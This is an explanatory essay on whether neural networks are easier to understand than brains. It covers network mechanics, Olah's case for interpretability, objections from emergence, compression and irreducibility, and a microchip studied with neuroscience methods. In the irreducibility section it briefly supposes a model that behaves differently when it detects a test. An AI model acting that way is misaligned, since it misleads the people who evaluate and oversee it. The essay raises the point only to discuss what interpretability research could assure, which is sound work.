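# Are neural networks easier to understand than human brains, and when might they become impossible to understand?

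## What it means to see inside a network or a brain

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns one set of numbers into another by passing them through many simple units, called neurons because they are loosely based on the brain's nerve cells. These networks can recognise faces and predict the shapes of proteins. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks that write prose and computer code. Neuroscientists have long tried to work out how brains produce behaviour. Researchers in a much younger field, interpretability, are trying to work out how artificial networks produce theirs.

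Nothing about a neural network's arithmetic is hidden. A trained network is a file of numbers and a recipe for multiplying and adding them. Anyone with the file can run the recipe, print every intermediate result and change any number to see what happens. Yet the people who make these systems mostly cannot say why one of them gave a particular answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that when a model summarises a financial document "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level," why it picks some words over others. The position in late 2026 is not very different. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that even computer scientists struggle to understand why AI applications produce certain outputs. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), every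 leading AI company now has a team whose job is to find out what its own AI is doing.

Ordinary software rarely poses this problem, because a programmer wrote each behaviour into it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), developers of neural networks design the training process and need not understand the mechanisms it produces.

### How a network computes

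In the 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt devised an artificial neuron called the perceptron. A textbook chapter, LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, illustrates it with somebody deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. The neuron has three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: is the weather good (x₁), will a partner come along (x₂), is the festival near public transit (x₃)? Each input has a weight, a number that fixes how much it counts. Here the weights are 6, 2 and 2. The neuron multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, here 5:

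output = 1 (go) if 6x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ > 5, and 0 (stay at home) otherwise.

Good weather alone gives 6, which is over the threshold. A willing partner and a nearby train on a rainy day give 2 + 2 = 4, which is not. So this neuron's output depends only on the weather. If the threshold is lowered to 3, a rainy day with a willing partner and a nearby train is also over it, even though the weights have not changed.

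Somebody picked those numbers by hand, as designers had to do for the earliest artificial neurons. Rosenblatt's advance, as the course text *Rosenblatt’s Perceptron* explains, was a rule that finds the weights from labelled examples. When the neuron gets an example right, the rule changes nothing. When the neuron outputs 0 and the label is 1, the rule raises the weight of every input that was on and lowers the threshold; for the opposite mistake it does the reverse. Suppose the threshold is back at 5 and the records show that the person did go on a rainy day, with a partner and by train. The total is 4, so the neuron wrongly outputs 0. The rule then adds 1 to the weights for company and the train and takes 1 off the threshold. The weights become 6, 3 and 3 and the threshold 4, without a designer choosing the new values. The total for that day is now 6, so the neuron correctly outputs 1.

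Modern training applies the same idea to billions of weights at once. The neurons give graded outputs instead of 0 or 1, so a small change in a weight makes a small change in the result. After each batch of examples, an algorithm calculates which direction of change in each weight would have reduced the error, and nudges the weight that way. A language model's examples are stretches of text, and its task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Hostages* (2026) estimates the amount of text at around ten trillion words or tokens, compared with perhaps a hundred million to a billion words that a person encounters by adulthood. Further rounds of training then adjust the model towards answers that people or automatic graders score highly. All of this pushes the weights towards numbers that work but, as Amodei points out, not towards numbers that a human could read.

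Neurons are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A neuron's activation is its value for a particular input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

Current language models use a design called the transformer, which adds another kind of part, the attention head. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text, and each layer updates those lists in two steps. First, attention heads copy information from one position to another. In "the violin had lost a string, so she took it to be mended", a head working at "it" might fetch information from "violin". The head uses the activations to calculate how much each earlier position matters, then brings over a mixture of information in those proportions. Second, the layer's neurons process each position separately. After the last layer, the model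 has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the program chooses the next token from among those with high scores. The calculation then repeats for the following token. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Beijing company Moonshot AI published with one of its large models, lists 93 layers and a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens.

### Nerve cells, synapses and parameters

A biological neuron works similarly in outline, but the details differ a good deal. It combines its inputs in the cell body and may fire if they reach a threshold. Some inputs excite the cell and others inhibit it, as Keller (2025) notes in lectures at the University of Edinburgh. The cell sends out brief electrical pulses, called spikes, whose timing can matter as well as their number. At a synapse, the junction between two cells, the signal usually turns chemical. *Low-Dimensional-Materials-Based Flexible Artificial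 Synapse*, a review of electronic imitations, describes how the pulse opens calcium channels, small sacs release neurotransmitter into the gap, the transmitter binds to receptors on the far side, and ions flow into the next cell. Synapses also change with use. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on brain-inspired hardware, lists changes in the release of transmitter, in the size of the tiny spines that receive it and in the physical connections themselves, although some synapses stay stable for long periods. An artificial network represents all of this with one number, the weight. Researchers have studied synapses mostly in cell cultures and living animals, so knowledge of human synapses remains limited, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*.

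The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is reliable only as an order of magnitude. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a 2009 study of four men's brains and calculated that such a small sample can only place the average between 73 and 99 billion. A second group used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of about 67 billion, and nobody has explained the difference. Synapses are far more numerous. *More than MACs* gives estimates of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, or about 6,000 for a typical neuron.

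The size of an artificial network is usually measured by its number of parameters, which are the weights plus a smaller number of other trained values such as thresholds. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI released in November 2026 for anyone to download, has about 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The makers of the leading closed models generally don't publish their parameter counts.

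Kimi K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters are better compared with the brain's synapses than with its 86 billion neurons, because a parameter mostly fixes the strength of one connection. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, has 1.56 billion parameters, according to *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), and 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. That is roughly 5,000 parameters per neuron, close to the brain's 6,000 synapses per neuron. The brain has between 36 and 360 times as many synapses as Kimi K3.1 Pro has parameters. Even this comparison is loose, since a single number can't record everything that happens in a synapse.

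### Access, explanation and assurance

Size is only part of what makes a system hard to understand, and "understand" can mean several things. *Seeing without knowing*, a critique of transparency as a way of holding algorithms to account, starts from the observation that people often treat seeing a system as the same as knowing how it works and being able to govern it. It helps to name these steps separately.

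*Access* is the ability to record and alter every part of a system. *Explanation* is an accurate account of the mechanism that produces the system's behaviour, short enough for a person to use. *Assurance* is justified confidence about what the system will not do, including on untested inputs.

An observer can have complete access to a system without understanding it. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to separate what a device does (it adds) from the steps it follows and from the hardware that carries them out. Imagine a simple register that holds each number on seven wires, each either on or off. A clerk keys in 89 and 12, and an observer with a probe on each wire sees the patterns 1011001 and 0001100 go in and 1100101 come out. The observer can read and flip any wire, but could fill notebooks with readings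 and still not understand what the register is doing. All those readings can be replaced by the explanation that the wires hold numbers in binary notation and the register adds them column by column from the right, carrying as it goes.

An explanation of how the register adds does not yet assure us that it will always add correctly. If the clerk keys in 100 and 30, the register shows 2, because its seven wires cannot hold a number above 127 and the last carry is lost. The explanation was correct but left out this limit.

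We can sometimes be sure what a system will do without being able to explain how it works. The register accepts only 128 × 128 = 16,384 pairs of numbers, so a patient person who knew nothing of binary could try every pair and list the wrong totals. A language model has far too many possible inputs for this. With a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, there are about four quadrillion possible prompts of just three tokens, and Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens. Confidence that such a model will never do something therefore has to come from something other than exhaustive testing.

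By definition, an explanation must be short and true of the mechanism. It has to be short because a printout of all the weights is also true, but provides only access. It has to be true of the mechanism because a plausible account may be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several widely used methods can yield convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have had no training and so have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which researchers using standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish.) Developers can write out every step of the training, but they cannot learn from that list what the finished weights do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes transparency of the whole model, of its individual components and of the training algorithm.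 It argues that deep learning lacks even the last of these, because researchers do not understand why its training methods work and cannot guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, usually explain them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a wheel in a picture or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge in a text. It often corresponds to a pattern across many neurons rather than a single one. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out one task. In an image-recognition network that Amodei describes, a car detector combines signals from detectors for wheels lower in the picture with other visual evidence. Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means switching off a component and seeing what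 changes, much as neurologists learn from patients with damage to one part of the brain. If the car detector responds just as strongly with the wheel detectors off, the proposed circuit is wrong or at least incomplete.

Even a well-tested circuit may not explain much about the rest of the network. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to accomplish other practical goals. Repairing one fault is enough to meet the second criterion. Predicting behaviour on arbitrary inputs is much harder, and assurance requires it. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind raised a related worry in Hindustan Times, that a neuron that recognises pointed objects might combine with one that represents socks to form part of something dangerous, which correct descriptions of each neuron alone would not reveal.

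Researchers disagree about how far complete access to a system helps them explain its behaviour or rule anything out, and about whether such access makes networks easier to understand than brains. The cases that follow range from a 1970s microchip and a worm's nervous system to current language models. For each, the report covers how much investigators could record and change, how much of the behaviour they could then explain, and what, if anything, they could rule out.

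## The argument from full access and the argument from complexity

Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, has made the best-known case that artificial networks are easier to understand than brains. In his essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he wrote that his job seemed much easier than a neuroscientist's, though he admitted that he knew little neuroscience. He listed six advantages that interpretability researchers have over neuroscientists. His main example is InceptionV1, a network that Google researchers built in 2014 to recognise objects in photographs.

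### Olah's six advantages

Neuroscientists can record from only some of the cells in a brain, have limited choice over which ones, and can show the animal only a limited number of pictures. Olah and his colleagues could record every neuron in a network as it processed millions of pictures. The recordings contain no noise, and the neurons never tire. Researchers who forget to test something can test the same unchanged neurons later.

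Researchers also know the weight of every connection in an artificial network and the formula that each neuron follows, so in principle they can work out the network's algorithm. Neuroscientists put great effort into mapping connectomes, the wiring diagrams of nervous systems, but Olah points out that a diagram alone does not show how strong each connection is, or whether it excites or inhibits the next cell.

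Many of those weights are repeats. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small sets of weights at every position in a picture. A detector for diagonal edges therefore has thousands of copies, and anyone who understands one understands them all. Olah says this often cuts the number of distinct neurons in the early layers of such networks by a factor of 10,000 or more. He estimated that V1, the first visual area of the human cortex, has about 150 million neurons, while all of early vision in InceptionV1, generously defined, has about 1,000 distinct ones. At ten minutes per neuron, one person could inspect those 1,000 in about a month of working days, but would need more than 12,000 years for V1. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage, because V1 also repeats similar detectors across the field of view, although no two of its cells are exact copies.

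Researchers can also generate a picture that strongly activates a chosen neuron, a technique called feature visualisation. They start with random noise and alter it step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs. It might detect a whole head, just an ear, or something that tends to appear near dogs. If the generated picture shows a complete head, the neuron responds to heads; if it shows only an eye, the neuron responds mainly to eyes. The search usually also favours natural-looking pictures, which can influence the result. Neuroscientists have tried something similar for brain cells, using an artificial network as a stand-in for the real cell, but a detail may then appear in the picture because the stand-in responds to it, even though the cell does not.

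Editing an artificial network is just as easy. Neuroscientists can silence cells or make them fire with optogenetics, which makes chosen cells sensitive to light. Researchers can set any artificial neuron to any value or change a single weight. Olah cites one group that removed trees and windows from computer-generated pictures by switching neurons off, and another that stopped a game-playing program from detecting one kind of enemy without harming its other skills. Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt a large piece of a network from scratch and inserted it into a model.

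Finally, anyone with a copy of InceptionV1 can study exactly the same network as everyone else. Each brain, by contrast, has its own cells, and researchers soon lose access to them because probes have to come out and animals die. Olah and his collaborators all knew neuron 447 in layer 4c as a car detector, and could build on each other's findings about it. He added as a bonus that his experiments did not make animals suffer.

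Five years later Olah put the case to neuroscientists in a keynote at Cosyne 2026, a computational neuroscience conference. He asked the organisers not to post the talk online, but one attendee described it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). Olah argued that language models are easier to study than brains, so if scientists cannot work out language models they probably cannot work out the brain either. He asked the audience to help, but they applauded a hostile question. The attendee agreed with his reasoning but thought he had misread the room, because many of the scientists who wanted to study intelligence in general had already moved to AI and those who remained mostly wanted to understand animals and brains. Their interest in animals and brains is not evidence that these are easier to understand.

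### What carries over to language models

Olah based his list on work on vision models, and parts of it are weaker for language models. Researchers can still record and edit everything, but a transformer's weights don't determine which parts of the input affect which others, because the attention heads calculate that afresh for each text. Repeated weights also save less work. A transformer applies the same neurons at every position in a text, but GPT-2 XL, which is tiny by current standards, still has 307,200 distinct neurons. Olah's imaginary inspector would need about 25 years to examine them.

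Feature visualisation is harder with text because text comes in separate tokens. Researchers can brighten a pixel slightly, but they have to replace a word with a whole different one. They can also no longer always study the same model, since outsiders cannot download the leading closed models, and companies replace their models so often that knowledge of a particular neuron soon goes out of date. Neurons are also an awkward unit of study. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, lists among the field's main problems that single neurons often encode several unrelated concepts, and notes that researchers have so far dissected only toy models and small fragments of larger ones.

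Even with these losses, no neuroscientist has anything like the same access to a brain. The sceptics mostly grant this, but they doubt whether access leads to explanation.

### Emergence

In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything in nature obeys the same fundamental laws, but denied that anyone could start from those laws and work out the rest. One of his examples is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom above a triangle of hydrogen atoms. The nitrogen can slip through the triangle, turning the pyramid inside out, and it does so about 30 billion times a second. The flip is ten times slower in a similar molecule twice as heavy, and nobody has observed it in a still heavier one. For a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms, it no longer makes sense to expect it. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist who studies sugar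 needs the idea of a fixed left- or right-handed shape, which means little for ammonia. Superconductivity, the flow of current without resistance, was harder to explain. Physicists took 30 years to do it after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

A network's weights and arithmetic are like those laws, in that researchers may have all of them and still be decades from an explanation. But physicists did explain superconductivity, and Anderson was defending the search for new concepts at each level. He thought it was nearly impossible to build up from the parts, but that working down from the whole to its parts could be fruitful. Researchers who look for circuits generally work downwards too, by choosing a behaviour and searching for the components responsible.

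Emergence can even make a system easier to describe. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a property emergent only if it permits a shorter description that still predicts what the system will do. Air is the standard example. An office contains about 10²⁵ molecules, according to *Prediction* (2010), and the path of each becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. Yet an engineer who knows the temperature, pressure and volume can ignore the molecules. The air in a sports hall is no harder to describe, and the averages are more reliable because there are more molecules. So a large number of parts does not by itself make a system inexplicable.

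It is unclear whether networks resemble air. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that the comparison works even for brains, because gas atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, while each brain cell may be unique and may carry effects of events going back to birth. Krakauer and colleagues make a similar point about language models, in which training adjusts every component individually to a complicated environment. Josh Batson (2026), in *Interpretability*, a lecture on Anthropic's research, says that methods from physics describe a network well before training, when its weights are random. After training, he says, the network is more like an organism, full of accidents of its history, and researchers have no strong theory of where its structures come from.

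So a trained network may have a shorter description, but somebody has to find it. OthelloGPT, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, may have one. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it, although nobody had programmed one. Krakauer and colleagues count this as possible evidence of emergence, but they note that another group described what looked like a board model as a large bag of rules of thumb, and that the evidence that the network used it to choose moves was weak.

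Writers on language models often use "emergence" in a different sense, to mean an ability that appears suddenly as models get larger. Wei and colleagues popularised this use in 2022. In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps might come from the scoring, which can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose an answer has five tokens and earns a mark only if all five are correct. If mistakes are independent, a model that gets each token right half the time scores 3%. At 80% per token it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%.

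Smooth scoring did not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) still found a tipping point on two multiple-choice exams once a model's error at predicting text fell below a certain level. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting point fell into two clusters on an addition task, again with a smooth score, which suggests that luck plays some part. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), lists several tasks as having real jumps, while a textbook treatment, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. The dispute matters more for forecasting what the next, larger model will be able to do than for explaining an existing one, since an ability that arrived gradually could have just as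 complicated a mechanism.

### Compression

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott raise a simpler objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind fills perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, so explaining the model means compressing it by a factor of more than a billion. If that were possible, they suggest, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary that keeps only the main patterns loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and those cases are often the dangerous ones. They also point to mechanistic interpretability's poor track record, including disappointing results from sparse autoencoders and a months-long study of DeepMind's Chinchilla model that yielded only a partial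 explanation.

*Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) explains why the problem gets worse as models grow. People can take in only so much information, so an explanation of a larger model has to leave out a larger share of it.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network is hard to compress because the world it has learned about is complex. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found such a short list for Go. People have written many books of advice on the game, but however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still contain a good deal of information about how to play better. Knowledge of everyday objects seems to be similar. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and they did not derive these facts from a principle. A network that recognises balloons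 must store such details. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, engineers could shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, to about 100,000 parameters but not easily further, and that is still too many for a person to read.

Lillicrap and Kording recommend studying how neural networks and brains learn. The code that defines and trains an image-recognition network can be under 100 lines long, and people understand it. Likewise, human DNA holds at most 6 billion bits, less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with the brain, so the rules for developing a brain may be far simpler than the resulting wiring. They have no doubt that an ImageNet network would be far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have all the information about the network and can run any experiment they like on it. But they argue that understanding either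 one may be too hard.

The argument from complexity is most convincing against a short account of everything a model does, which people seldom need. Sarkar gives the example of an employee who arrives late and explains that the bus was cancelled, which is a good explanation even though it leaves out almost everything about the employee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) similarly treats a scientific explanation as an answer to why a particular phenomenon occurred, and a good one as exploiting regularities in the observations. One sentence can explain how to look up a number in a city's telephone directory, though no paragraph could hold all the numbers. A language model might likewise store many unrelated facts and retrieve them in a way that people can describe briefly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a similar hope, which it names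 Explanatory Optimism, as the unstated assumption of the whole field. The paper defines this as the view that humans can understand the algorithms that let networks handle new cases, and acknowledges that it is a conjecture.

The lost exceptions are a more serious problem. The cash register's rule of addition needed only one extra sentence, about totals above 127. Nobody knows how many such sentences a description of a language model would need, and anyone who wants assurance about the model needs all the ones that matter.

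Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study fronts and pressure instead of molecules. They favour representation engineering, in which researchers look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. They observe that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the whole matters more than any one part. This may well be a better way to influence a model, but their own objection still applies to it. A pattern that stands for honesty in most conversations is also a summary, and may miss the rare cases.

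### Computational irreducibility

An astronomer can calculate where the Earth will be in a thousand years without calculating its position on every day until then. Other processes seem to allow no such shortcut. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can work out its outcome with much less computation than it takes to run the process. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, developed the idea using cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a rule sets every cell on or off according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 rules of this kind, and some produce patterns that look random.

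In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram built a simple learning system out of such cells. Each position in a grid follows one of two rules. A program switches the rule at one position at random, keeps the change if the result is no worse, and repeats. In one experiment, the goal was a pattern that lasted exactly 50 steps. The program succeeded, and repeated runs found different solutions, most of them too complicated to follow. A person could design a simple solution by using the second rule at a single well-chosen position, but random changes did not normally find it. Wolfram compares training to building a wall out of whatever stones are lying around. The wall stands, but there may be no "global human-level explanation" of its shape. He also thinks such systems would lose much of their power if they were made understandable.

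In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the AI policy writer Dean Ball groups neural networks with markets and biological evolution as orders that nobody designed, and he expects laws demanding perfect explanations of them to age badly. Ball also quotes Olah, who has suggested that many of a network's rarest features may be a kind of "dark matter" that researchers cannot detect.

Wolfram's experiments show that training can produce a mess even when a tidy solution exists, but not that it always does. InceptionV1's car detector takes input from wheel detectors, much as an engineer might have designed it. Cammarata and colleagues understood one piece of a network well enough to rebuild it. Wolfram thinks that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", parts or aspects that do allow shortcuts, but he doubts that those in a neural network will match anything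 people care about.

The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such pockets in his own automata. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they grouped neighbouring cells into blocks and asked whether the blocks followed a rule of their own. Rule 146 shows how this can work. Under it, a cell will be on at the next step if it and both its neighbours are on now, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The pattern looks random, but three adjacent cells can all be on only if they and the cell at each end were all on one step earlier. A run of three therefore comes only from a run of five, a run of five only from a run of seven, and so on. If the longest run in the starting row is 99 cells, we know without running the automaton that no run of three or more can be left after 49 steps.

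Israeli and Goldenfeld found block descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules, though not all of these descriptions were simpler in this way. The 240 include rule 110, which mathematicians have proved irreducible. Nobody can predict its full pattern without running it, but we can be sure that the sequence off-on-off-on-off never appears after the start. However, unlike an automaton, which applies one rule everywhere, a network has different weights throughout, and Israeli and Goldenfeld limit their conclusion to systems that follow very simple rules.

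Irreducibility also limits prediction, but an explanation can be found after the network has run. A researcher with full access can run a network on one prompt, record every step and then look for the reason behind the answer. *The limited upside of interpretability*, which applies Wolfram's idea to AI safety, quotes ecologists who say they can often explain how an ecosystem changed, although they could not have predicted it. The post argues that this is a problem, because a safety plan has to work in advance. A reader replied with the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but a person who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Some safety questions may be as broad as whether AlphaZero will win, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Others, such as whether it will ever reveal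 a particular password, could depend on the details of a single prompt.

### Are brains easier to study region by region?

A few writers reverse Olah's comparison. In *The case for radical optimism about interpretability* (2021), Quintin Pope asks readers to imagine studying alien machines that they cannot pause or copy, using 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per machine, each much larger than the circuits around it. Few people would expect much progress, yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward. Robert Heath reported similar results in humans in 1963, and the method has worked in every vertebrate scientists have tried it on. Pope suspects that brains are easier to interpret than networks of the same size, partly because brains have sparser connections and specialised regions. Lillicrap and Kording also mention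 that modularity might make real brains easier to understand.

A related argument is that brain regions are similar across individuals. The substantia nigra, a small structure deep in the brain, does much the same job in the same place in everyone, and in other species too, because genes direct most of the long-range wiring before birth. But if an artificial network is trained twice, the same function may end up in different places.

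This is an advantage for anyone who wants to apply findings from one brain to another. The advantage over networks is smaller than it looks, because all copies of a trained network are identical, and a function found in one copy is in the same place in all of them. Fixed wiring also does not guarantee fixed functions. The connections in an artificial network are fixed too, yet changing only the weights can make it do entirely different things. Pope concedes that selective publication may make brain research look better than it is, and that neuroscientists have had far more time.

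One commenter on Pope's post distinguished useful clues about what a system is doing from understanding how and why it does it. Clues are easy to get from networks too. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, calculates its own chances of winning, and its engineers could watch that number during a match. Olds and Milner's electrodes gave a similar clue, showing that certain places in the brain are involved in reward, but not what the cells there compute.

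## A microchip studied with the methods of brain science

Neuroscientists can seldom check whether a method has given them the right answer, because nobody knows in detail how a brain works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) therefore tried neuroscience methods on a machine that engineers already understood. They analysed the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an Atari games console, as if it were the brain of an unfamiliar animal.

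Other scientists had imagined something similar. In 2002 the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a neuropsychologist who gathers a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, picks out the few that have only video problems, and finds that their damage overlaps at the video card. She has learned that the display depends on the card, but she still doesn't know how the computer works.

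Jonas and Kording had a much more precise tool, a simulation of the chip's individual transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. Enthusiasts in the Visual6502 project had stripped the chip's packaging with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors connect. Their simulator calculates the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a separate behaviour. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working joystick, so the chip only started each one up. The researchers could still record everything without noise, at about 1.5 gigabytes per simulated second, and alter any transistor.

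### What engineers know about the chip

The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. The instruction might be to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold eight bits each. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic logic unit, the part that does sums, and the result goes into a register or back to memory.

Each of these parts consists of smaller ones. The arithmetic unit contains an adder that works in binary, like the cash register described earlier, with a small circuit for each column. In its simplest form, this circuit takes two bits and has two outputs. The sum output is on if exactly one of the bits is on, and the carry output is on if both are. Engineers build such circuits from logic gates, and each gate from a few transistors. One common gate, NAND, is off only when both its inputs are on. Anyone who wants to know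 how the chip adds can therefore think about gates and ignore the transistors, and a programmer can ignore the gates as well.

The 6502 has these levels because a small team designed it over a few years, and designing thousands of transistors would have been very hard without grouping them into blocks. Bill Mensch, one of the main designers, calls himself a "tall, thin man", which according to Archaeology's *“Digital archaeologists” excavate the microprocessor* is engineers' slang for somebody who understands a processor from the silicon up to the whole system. Jonas explains in *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* that he and Kording chose the chip because people had designed everything from the transistors to the software, so the two researchers knew what a good answer would look like.

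### What the brain scientists' methods found

Jonas and Kording first analyzed the chip's wiring diagram, applying an algorithm they had developed for connectomes to the part that holds three of the chip's registers. The algorithm sorted transistors into types by their connections, much as an anatomist sorts nerve cells. The types made some sense. One contained transistors that store a bit in time with the clock, two contained mostly inverters, which turn "on" into "off", and another controlled the link between the registers and the wires that carry data. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the apparent types came from each transistor's place in the surrounding circuit. Nobody could have learned from these types that the chip fetches and carries out instructions.

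Next came lesions. Jonas and Kording jammed each transistor in the "on" position, one at a time, and checked whether each game still got as far as drawing its first frame. Jamming any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Another 200 each stopped two games, 186 stopped just one, and 1,565 made no difference. (The published figures add up to 3,511, one too many.)

The 186 transistors seem the most informative, but no part of the chip is there to run Donkey Kong in particular. The game is a program that the chip reads from memory. It dates from 1981, and the chip came out in 1975, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Still, jamming a certain transistor might stop Donkey Kong while Space Invaders and Pitfall start normally. A neurologist whose patient had lost one ability and kept two others might conclude that the damaged spot was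 responsible for the lost ability, and the same reasoning would wrongly identify this as a Donkey Kong transistor.

The transistor might instead belong to the carry circuit for one column of the adder. If Donkey Kong needs that carry while starting up and the other two games don't, only Donkey Kong fails when the transistor is disabled. The experiment would correctly show that Donkey Kong needs the transistor, but not that the transistor is specific to Donkey Kong, since a fourth game might need it too, and so might Pitfall a minute later. Some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed unnecessary may also be used, but only after the first frame. Jonas and Kording called the lesion result "grossly misleading". They thought lesions would be more useful if the chip were repeating a single operation, such as one kind of sum, because a whole game uses many operations at once.

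Neuroscientists also look for cells that respond to a particular stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared each transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A small number of transistors seemed strongly tuned to brightness, and some spiked most at a particular level. The researchers showed five examples, and knew from the chip's design that none of the five was directly involved in brightness. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game. If the screen is mostly dark during one stage, any transistor active then will seem tuned to darkness.

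They then looked for transistors that switched together. In a random set of 64, most pairs showed little or no correlation, but large groups switched at the same moment at a different rate than in a shuffled version of the recording, so the transistors were not independent. Pairs can be weakly correlated even when the whole group is strongly coordinated. In the one-bit adder, for example, if the two inputs turn on and off at random, knowing one doesn't help you guess the sum, but knowing both determines it. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination of weak correlations and strong coordination, and researchers often hope to learn from it how the cells interact. Very simple switches also produced it here, so the pattern alone isn't enough to distinguish between quite different mechanisms.

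Many brain recordings measure the combined activity of a region instead of single cells. Average activity in regions of the chip looked surprisingly like these recordings, with different rhythms in different places, although the rhythms were only side effects of the computation. Jonas and Kording also tried Granger causality, a method that counts one region as influencing another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's future activity. The method correctly showed the registers influencing the accumulator, where the chip collects results. In Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers, and in Donkey Kong it linked two parts of the decoder that work independently. A researcher without the chip's design could not have told the correct findings from the errors.

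Finally, Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction to all 3,510 transistors together. This method finds a few signals that, mixed in different proportions, roughly reproduce the whole recording. They chose six signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals in the chip whose purpose they knew. One matched the clock that synchronises the chip's parts, another matched the clock's opposite phase, and a third matched the line that switches between reading and writing memory. These matches were real, but the clock synchronises every operation, so finding it doesn't show what the chip is computing. The researchers could name the signals only because they already had a list to compare them with, and nobody has such a list for a brain.

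### Is the comparison fair?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop at MIT in 2015, some people told him they had had the same idea years earlier. Others said he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Science News that the paper expressed what most thoughtful people believed but hadn't said aloud. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in their responses, have backup circuits, rewire themselves as they learn, and evolved rather than being designed.

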